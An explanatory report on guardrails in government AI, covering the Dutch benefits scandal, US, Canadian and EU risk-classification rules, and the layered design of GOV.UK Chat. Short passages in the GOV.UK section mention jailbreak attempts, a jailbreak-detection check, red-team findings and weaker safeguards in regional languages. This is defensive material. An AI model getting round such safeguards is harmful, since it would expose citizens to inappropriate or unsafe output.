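# Built-in guardrails for government AI systems and how they are tested

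## What government AI guardrails are and whose interests they protect

Government AI guardrails are protections that public agencies and their suppliers build into AI systems, or into the procedures around them, to prevent, limit or correct harmful behaviour. Governments use AI to score benefit claims, match faces, answer citizens' questions and carry out office tasks. Some guardrails serve safety, which means protecting people, property or the state from harm such as crime, fraud, accidents or attacks. Others serve individual rights, which are a person's legal claims against the state, here mainly to privacy, equal treatment, free speech and a fair procedure. These aims can conflict, as they did in the Netherlands during the 2010s, when a tax office that used a scoring model among other tools to find benefit fraud pushed thousands of families into debt.

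### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced its childcare allowance in 2005. Parents estimated their costs for the coming year, and the tax administration paid an advance after minimal checks and verified the details later. To choose which applications to check more closely, it used a "risk classification model", a program that scored how likely each application was to be incorrect. The Council of Europe's constitutional advisers, the Venice Commission, reviewed the case at the Dutch parliament's request. Their *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) dates the computer system to 2011, while Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the model to 2013.

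The model learned from past applications that the administration had classed as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen risk factors, and an application's risk score was the sum of the points it received for each factor whose criteria it met. Factors with more weight added more points. The administration approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who got no explanation for the high score. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher.

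The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence seems weak, because a yes/no field that raises the scores of foreigners sorts people by nationality, even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike. Citizenship also did not determine who could claim, since any parent who lived legally in the country and worked or studied there was eligible. The Dutch data protection authority also found discrimination and fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of applicants' dual nationality, which it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The administration should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports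 that it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

When the model selected a family, the family's payments stopped at once. Officials then asked for more evidence and often refused to say what was missing. An unsigned childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share was enough for officials to reclaim the whole year's allowance, sometimes around €30,000, which the Venice Commission describes as the "all or nothing approach". The demands could reach back five years. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 were also given the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, and so lost the right to repay in instalments. Evictions, bankruptcies and divorces followed, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

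By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report. Each recognised parent is due at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. These figures cover the whole affair, not just the parents whom the model selected. They are also disputed. By June 2026 the newspaper NRC had reported that at least 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly. The responsible minister rejected that account in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), but also declined to reopen the assessments. The surviving mail records show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied.

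Between 2012 and 2019, the administration deemed about 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. The Venice Commission reports that the label was unjustified in 94% of those cases. "Unjustified" includes cases where officials had not properly recorded a reason, so the figure is the share of accusations that the state could not support, not the share of people proved innocent.

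In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the Hague District Court held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) noted the ruling in their parliamentary questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A model is the component that turns an input into an output, such as an application into a score, a photograph into a match, or a question into a paragraph. A system is the model together with the data, software, staff and rules that turn its output into an action that affects a person. In the Dutch case, the model produced a number that the rest of the system used to stop a family's money.

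A guardrail inside the model changes what the model computes. Deleting the citizenship field would have been one example. Developers can also train a language model (an AI model that produces text in reply to text, such as the models behind chatbots) to decline certain requests. Such changes have limits. A model without a citizenship field may still reproduce part of the same pattern through a proxy, or stand-in, such as postcode, which can correlate with ethnicity.

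Other guardrails are in the software around the model. This software can block an output, hold it for a person to review, log it, or restrict who sees it. In the Dutch case, a few lines of code could have required an official to examine the file before a high score could suspend a payment, and the official's screen could have listed the factors behind the score.

The remaining guardrails are procedural rules about what people must do before, during and after the system's use. Legara, Jose and Martinez, who work on AI for the Philippine education ministry, give a modest example in *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026). It concerns a tool that analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could view the risk scores, a protocol against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring a child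 to someone qualified to help. None of these conditions changes the model, and Legara and colleagues argue that ordinary model testing misses them because it measures the software and leaves out the institution that will use it.

Which of these would have helped Dutch parents most? Probably the procedural ones. Suppose the administration had removed citizenship from the model and changed nothing else. Fewer foreign parents would have come under suspicion because of their passports, but a parent of any nationality with a missing signature would still have owed the full year. The compensation scheme's own criteria point the same way. To decide whether the tax office treated a parent with individual bias, one of the grounds for recognition, assessors look at five things, which the Ministerie van Financiën lists:

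- whether officials stopped the allowance without an individual assessment;
- whether they demanded too broad a set of documents;
- whether they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- whether they failed to ask again when information was incomplete;
- whether they cut or refused the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

Every item concerns the conduct of an office, and none mentions a risk score.

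The administration had passed up chances to install procedural guardrails. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, advised assessing each case individually where parents had not paid their share, but the tax administration did not follow the advice. The law's hardship clause should have let officials soften a rule that was too harsh, but it covered only a narrow question about assets. Complaints went through a telephone call centre. Amnesty International found that nobody had assessed the model's effect on human rights before it went into use.

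The citizenship field still mattered, because even with a perfect hardship clause, foreign parents would have faced more investigations than Dutch ones. Officials also sorted people by nationality without using the model, so fixing it would not have ended the practice. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In a separate case over a tax-office blacklist of suspected fraudsters, WTOP (2022) reported that an internal investigation found staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk.

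### Four kinds of government system

Scoring models, like the Dutch one, assign a number or category to a person or case, and an agency uses the result to decide whom to check, pay, inspect or help. The harm usually comes from the action the agency takes in response to a high score.

Biometric matching compares measurements of a body, most often a face, with stored ones. An automated passport gate, for example, compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Searching a crowd for people on a police watchlist is harder, because the system compares every passer-by with many stored faces and each comparison is another chance of a wrong match.

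A government chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. For example, a tax office's website assistant might tell a self-employed plumber whether to register for sales tax. The assistant makes no formal decisions, but a plumber who trusts a wrong answer can miss a deadline and owe a penalty, and the office may never learn why.

Agents are AI systems that use software tools to take actions as well as produce text. A benefits office could have one open a new claim, fetch the income records, write to the claimant for a missing payslip and update the file. A person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may change the record before anyone looks. The guardrails that matter most are therefore the permissions the office grants the agent and the ability to undo its actions.

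Real deployments mix these. An agent that processes claims may use a scoring model, and any flaws in the score then affect how the agent handles the claim.

### Why government is a special kind of user

Banks also run fraud models, and a bank can freeze an account because of a bad score. The state differs from a bank in three ways, although the distinction is not absolute, because a person whom every bank turns away is in a similar position.

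The state can use the law to compel people. The Dutch tax administration, for example, could stop an allowance, demand repayment of several years of it and refuse to accept instalments. When parents won in the lower courts, the administration appealed to the highest administrative court, which sided with it until October 2019.

People usually cannot get a government service elsewhere, either. A dissatisfied bank customer can threaten to leave, and enough departures will get a manager's attention. Dutch parents had no other office to turn to for childcare allowance, so the pressure to correct mistakes had to come from law, journalism and parliament, and it took years.

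The state also owes people reasons and a fair procedure. Dutch administrative law already barred official orders that harm a person out of proportion to their purpose. The highest administrative court held that this rule could not apply to reclaimed childcare allowance, then reversed itself in 2019. European data protection law adds a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dutch administration could argue that its decisions were not solely automated because an official looked at the high-scoring applications, but an official who cannot see why a score is high has little to review. In the United States, federal rules attach extra duties to "high-impact AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

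These duties depend on people knowing that a system exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Only 28 have independent oversight bodies. In most of the world, a parent in the same position as the Dutch parents would still have trouble finding out that they had a score to contest.

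### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm is a case that a system flags or blocks but should have let pass, and a missed case is one that it lets pass but should have flagged or blocked. False alarms tend to harm rights and missed cases tend to harm safety, though either can harm both.

Denmark's welfare authorities use an algorithm, the "Model Abroad", to find people who have moved abroad without reporting it and still collect benefits. The algorithm relies partly on nationality. According to an Amnesty International report that Fortune (2024) covered, 90% of the cases that officials opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud. These investigations harmed the rights of people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom came under suspicion partly because of their citizenship. They also harmed the safety goal by taking up time that investigators could have spent on real fraud.

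A missed case here is someone who has left Denmark but keeps drawing benefits unnoticed, at taxpayers' direct expense. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of these cases the model misses, which could be hardly any or nearly all. Missed cases can also harm people's rights, though less directly, as happened in the Netherlands. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal ring had gone undetected for years while recruiting people to register as Dutch residents, claim housing and healthcare subsidies, and return home. Under pressure from politicians and the public, the tax administration then adopted the harsh methods that harmed parents claiming childcare allowance, who had no part in the scheme.

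The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on the procedure that follows it, so a 90% rate of false alarms isn't damning by itself either. Finding ten real frauds in a hundred investigations may be worth it if each investigation is a polite letter that takes five minutes to answer, but it isn't if each one stops the money someone needs for rent.

Agencies can often flag fewer honest people or miss fewer dishonest ones by moving the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, but reducing one error increases the other. A more accurate model can reduce both, which benefits the treasury and claimants alike, provided it detects the right thing. The Dutch model learned to recognise incorrect applications, and the tax authorities themselves described it as a check for inaccuracy, but officials treated inaccuracy as fraud. A more accurate version would have found more errors such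 as missing signatures, not necessarily more fraud.

Telling parents which document was missing would also have served both sides, without any AI. Honest parents could have sent the document, and investigators would have had more time for claims with problems that no document could resolve.

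## Deciding which protections a system needs

An agency that plans to use an AI system has to decide early how much protection the system needs. An appeals process is necessary for a tool that can stop a family's income but not for one that searches old engineering reports. Most governments decide by sorting systems according to the harm they could do. In the United States, agencies have a full set of extra duties for systems in the upper category and none of those duties for the rest.

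The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21 for short, sets the current US rules. Its author, Russell Vought, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

### The "principal basis" test

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect must be on someone's civil rights or privacy; access to housing, credit, work or government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; or strategic assets such as classified information.

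The importance of a decision is usually obvious, but how far it rests on the AI is much harder to judge, because an official has normally seen other evidence too. The memorandum doesn't define "principal", although the phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have more than one. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an official's approval doesn't determine whether it is.

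The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include face recognition by police, crime forecasting, medical diagnosis, limits on protected speech, immigration risk assessments, detection of benefit fraud, and hiring and firing federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the system doesn't meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision, with its justification.

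OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the high-impact rules but doesn't require them to. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes computer systems used for intelligence, weapons and military command. Other policies govern those systems.

### Three systems classified

A tax office chatbot that tells self-employed people when their payments are due would probably not be high-impact, because the office bases no decisions on its answers and none of the 15 categories covers general advice. The test largely misses the harm to a plumber who trusts a wrong answer, because the plumber is not an official. If the office later let the chatbot decide who gets a penalty cancelled, it would need to classify the chatbot again.

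A benefit-fraud score is on the presumed list, so the agency has to look at what follows a high score. If payments stop at once, as they did in the Netherlands, the score is a principal basis for cutting someone's income, and the system is high-impact. If a high score only moves a file to the top of an official's pile, and the official decides from the evidence in the file, the agency could argue for an exemption. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the score still determines whom the office investigates, and an investigation that demands years of receipts can itself have a significant effect on a family. It is safer to treat the score as high-impact unless being selected for review has almost no effect on the claimant.

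Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to check identities in the field. An agent photographs a person, and the app compares the face with government records. Biometric identification in law enforcement is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and an agent with little other information will act on the match. Both agencies classed the app as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The classification applies to the use, not the software, so a press office that used the same matching model to sort its own photographs would not have the duties that come with a high-impact classification.

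### What a high-impact system must have

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use, or else stop using the AI. Vought requires them to:

- test the system before deployment, with expected real-world outcomes in mind;
- complete an AI impact assessment;
- monitor the system in use for failures and for harm to people's rights;
- train and assess the staff who operate it;
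- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe (a mechanism that puts the system into a harmless state when something goes wrong) where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that can't see a vendor's code or training data still has to test the system. It can send queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.

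In the impact assessment, the agency must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, support them with metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare them with how it does the job now. It must summarise the data behind the system, explain why the data suits the purpose, and describe any information about legally protected groups. It must also cover how using the AI, or not using it, could affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how it plans to remedy harms such as unlawful discrimination. Finally, it must set out costs and savings, and a schedule for repeating the assessment.

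Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the document. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. Under this process, a Dutch tax official in 2013 would have had to sign off on using the citizenship field. But M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessment, so outsiders usually see only a short entry in the agency's yearly inventory of AI uses.

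A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum gives no figure for "limited", so a pilot could in principle cover many people for a long time.

A chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Determining that the system isn't high-impact takes far less work. It removes all seven practices at once and needs only a written explanation from an "appropriate agency official", so an agency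 that finds one practice inconvenient has an incentive to reclassify the whole system.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

Under President Biden, OMB director Shalanda Young's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorted AI systems into two overlapping categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation that affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

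Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI both needed an impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation and monitoring. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to measure whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, assess whether ordinary data fields could act as proxies for race or another protected characteristic, and consult affected communities. They had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them. They also had to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, except in fraud and criminal investigations.

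After the merger in M-25-21, agencies have one determination to make instead of two. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told IAPP that this would be "significantly easier" for them. The merger also extended appeals and public feedback to systems that affect only safety. But M-25-21 dropped the individual notice, the opt-out and the explicit comparison of demographic groups. Discrimination law still applies, and the impact assessment must still deal with unlawful discrimination, but agencies no longer have a specific instruction to measure it. The loss of notice seems the most serious, because the right to appeal depends on it.

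OMB also made it easier for a system to leave the upper category, a change that got less attention. The 2024 presumption covered any AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity. The 2025 presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is what the agency is trying to determine in the first place. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could remove a system from the category, and the officer had to document a risk assessment first and report the removal to OMB within 30 days.

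### Canada and the European Union

Canada scores each system instead of asking a yes-or-no question as the United States does. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Answers about the decision, the data and the people affected add points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. Other questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these takes 15% off its raw score.

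Duties increase with the level. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A system with a raw score of 55% starts at level III, but strong safeguards can bring it down to level II, so a department can in effect replace a human decision-maker with other protections. Departments must publish their results, which at least lets outsiders challenge the answers.

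Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits. A listed system doesn't count as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. This resembles the "principal basis" test, except that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A fraud score built on claimants' personal characteristics would therefore stay high-risk even if an official reviewed each case carefully.

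Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints, but it does not produce a score. The body must then notify the national market surveillance authority, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide* explains.

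These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service, but the source for that date, the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, analyses the proposal before it was adopted.

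The amendment kept the assessment, but agencies may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the material. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could narrow the exercise to data protection. The worry is reasonable, because a data protection assessment might well have caught the Dutch records of dual nationality but would probably have missed the "all or nothing" approach to repayment.

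### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, asked 28 US agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The table draws on the resulting article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
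| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance record for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported guardrails in place for its one high-impact use, but listed the independent review as not completed and monitoring as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory |
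| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records-management system; its one deployed high-impact use was still incomplete |
| General Services Administration | Terminated nothing; published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice | Published no update and did not reply |
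| Homeland Security | Published no update until July |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that the agencies' inventories are self-reported and inconsistent. A completed "monitoring" field doesn't prove that anyone is monitoring the system, and an empty list of high-impact systems warrants the same caution. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better high-impact classification at the agency in September 2026.

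Agents at ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had used the Mobile Fortify app since May 2025. By January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and it had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. Agents were still using the app in April.

The Department of Homeland Security's July update filled in most of the missing sections for its more than 50 high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update also shows other ways agencies can avoid the rules. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries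 too. The Transportation Security Administration upgraded one screening tool to high-impact, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

ICE retired two high-impact systems. One, the "Hurricane Score," had since 2019 rated non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other was a résumé screener that had run for only a few months. The inventory includes no reason for the retirements. The deadline may have forced them, or ICE may have stopped finding the tools useful.

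### Can agencies classify their way out?

Critics had expected reclassification. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, calls the "principal basis" wording a possible loophole. High-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, so an agency can nearly always say that the person's judgement was the principal basis. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

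The figures partly support the critics. Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% that were rights- or safety-impacting the year before. Growth in minor uses could by itself explain that drop. The stronger evidence is that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they weren't, about one for every four they kept in the category. In the January count, Homeland Security had taken out 46 uses and kept 51.

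The Department of Health and Human Services classed two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, against 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs. One of the systems it removed from the high-impact category handles reports about the safety of migrant children who have left the department's care. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, the tool was described in 2024 as recommending which reports staff should read first. The 2025 entry, under a new title, mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete.

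If the department really dropped the ranking, the lower classification may be right, since a tool that copies names and dates into a database has little effect on decisions. If the ranking is still there, the AI influences which child waits. The department's published justification is about two sentences long, too short for outsiders to tell whether the ranking was dropped.

Defenders of a narrow test reply that staff time is limited. If every document search tool needs an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and an appeals route, staff will have less time for the face-matching app. This is a reasonable argument for some of the systems in the table. An impact assessment for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's office assistant, for example, would make few people safer. But the argument would be more persuasive if agencies had visibly focused their effort on the serious cases. Homeland Security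 exempted 46 uses, yet its agents used Mobile Fortify for at least eight months before the department finished the paperwork.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, made a similar argument in August 2026. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* blames agencies for being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, therefore advised agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. These include screening résumés and scoring and ranking applicants, even though hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

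Kupor, who directs OPM, accepts that human sign-off alone is not enough to exempt a system from high-impact treatment. The official must review the underlying application, use it to justify the decision, and be able to reach the same result without the AI's summary. Each score must trace back to the applicant's own answers and the agency's adopted criteria. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the system as high-impact. An agency that relies on the exemption must document the facts that support it.

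In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will plainly affect who gets hired. The exemption also requires officials to read every full application, which takes back much of the time saved, because a screening tool saves time mainly by letting officials read less. With thousands of applicants and a target of 80 days, officials will probably skip some of that reading, and the exemption will then no longer apply.

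The objection is largely right about how agencies have used the test, though a broader test alone would not fix the problem. Friedler's question would cover spelling checkers and search engines as well as fraud scores. Canada's graded levels look like a better remedy, because a system that drops a level there keeps some duties, so an agency gains less by understating the risk. Under the existing US rules, an agency could at least check whether its officials exercise the judgement that its exemption depends on, by giving some of them the same files without the AI's output and comparing the decisions.

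OPM's template for these determinations commits an agency to reconsider if audits show that the human review isn't working. Agencies may have reason to reconsider before an audit. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

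## Building protection into a language-model service

Engineers usually build several layers of protection into a service that runs on a language model, because each layer lets some errors through. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, is a useful example because its developers have published much of its design. It uses official guidance to answer questions in the government's phone app, and it runs on Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic.

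In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the GOV.UK chatbot whether capital gains tax is due when someone gives a house to their sister. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot answered that no tax would be due. UK tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax even though no money changed hands. LITRG did not trace the error to a particular layer, but the published design suggests which layers could have caught it.

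### The route of one question

Some protection comes with the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and the British team uses the model without further training. These refusals don't prevent mistakes about tax law, and a model's safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* reports that testers in Singapore who tried to get past language models' safeguards succeeded more often in regional languages.

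The agency adds system instructions, which the software sends to the model with every question. GOV.UK Chat's instructions tell the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to cite it. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service team credits these instructions with improving accuracy and preventing invented links.

An agency can change a model's instructions in minutes, which is convenient but risky. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) gave one model the same 50 short cases about street design and varied only the instructions. With a single author's instructions, the model chose a compromise in 24% of cases. With instructions from a shared collection that community groups had helped write, it did so in about half of them. The pilot is small, but it supports Mushkani's argument that agencies should keep numbered versions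 of their instructions and log which version produced each answer. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an answer changed because of a new policy, a new model or an edit to one sentence.

The software checks the question for personal data before passing it to the model. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the science ministry's public record of the system, describes simple pattern matching. Text with an @ sign in the middle counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a card number. If the software finds either, it rejects the question and tells the user. It would not recognise the sister's name or a description of her illness.

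A language model then decides whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into producing something inappropriate or harmful. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the result as either a pass or a fail. A router sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. If a message is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. The question about the house would probably pass all these checks, as it should.

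Next, the software retrieves official text for the model to work from. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Removing unsuitable pages, such as those likely to contain personal data, leaves about 100,000, which the software splits into roughly 700,000 passages. It picks the passages closest in meaning to the question and ranks current guidance higher. Without official text, general models tend to answer anyway. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tested several on questions that citizens ask government and found that they very rarely declined to answer and gave very long answers.

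Retrieval helps only if it finds the right passage. If the software finds a page about gifts but misses the rule about market value, the model can write a fluent answer that leaves out the tax.

After the model drafts an answer, another model call checks the draft against a numbered list of rules prohibiting such things as personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks a rule, the software withholds it. According to Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added this filter after red teaming (testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave) exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the instructions. The filter would probably not stop a polite, confident answer that was wrong about capital gains tax.

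The team chose one combined check because it was faster and cheaper than a separate check for each rule, although a long combined prompt is harder to inspect and may fail more easily. Speed matters because the filter checks the whole answer before the user sees any of it. The average wait was 10.7 seconds, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Showing the answer as the model writes it would require redesigning some of the guardrails.

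The user then sees the answer, with links to its sources and a reminder to check them. This protection is weak because it relies on someone who didn't know the answer to notice when it is wrong. In early tests, some users thought the answers had to be accurate because they came from GOV.UK, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

The system also stores conversations so that staff can look for faults. In the pilots, it could not transfer users to a person. Some users wanted an adviser with access to their records, and the team is working on a way to transfer users to departments' support staff. A transfer might have been the best protection for the house question, since an adviser would ask what the house was worth and whether the owner had lived in it.

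### GOV.UK Chat's results and current status

The team ran two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only answered questions, the chatbot accurately answers about 79% of in-scope questions.

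Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete rather than false. Incomplete answers can still cost people money. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment, and the answer began with a firm no. That is correct only if the person's total income is no more than £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking the threshold, but a reader in a hurry could easily stop at the first line. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample.

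The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots and reports that the guardrails stopped them all. The count can only include recognised attempts, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to DSIT, the government's AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient, but both sets of findings included a warning that nobody could guarantee that every attack would fail.

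GOV.UK Chat became available to all app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about one in seventy had tried the chatbot by then. In August the team still called it "experimental" (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026) and planned to begin testing ways to offer it across the GOV.UK website later in the year.

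### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. Reporters from two news sites, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal.

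The city could have protected users by comparing each draft answer with the text of its rules, or by using fixed answers written by lawyers for topics where a mistake leads someone to break the law. It could also have switched off the housing and employment topics once the errors were public. A filter against abuse or jailbreaks would have been little use here, because a business owner can ask about tips politely and still get advice that breaks the law.

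New York City left the chatbot online. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had discussed on a panel an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Kim said government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep the chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

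Eric Adams, then mayor, defended the chatbot and argued that improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s… business chatbot*. Developers can get the real questions they need to improve a system from a limited group who know they are taking part in a trial, as the British team did when it capped its app test at 2,000 people and four weeks.

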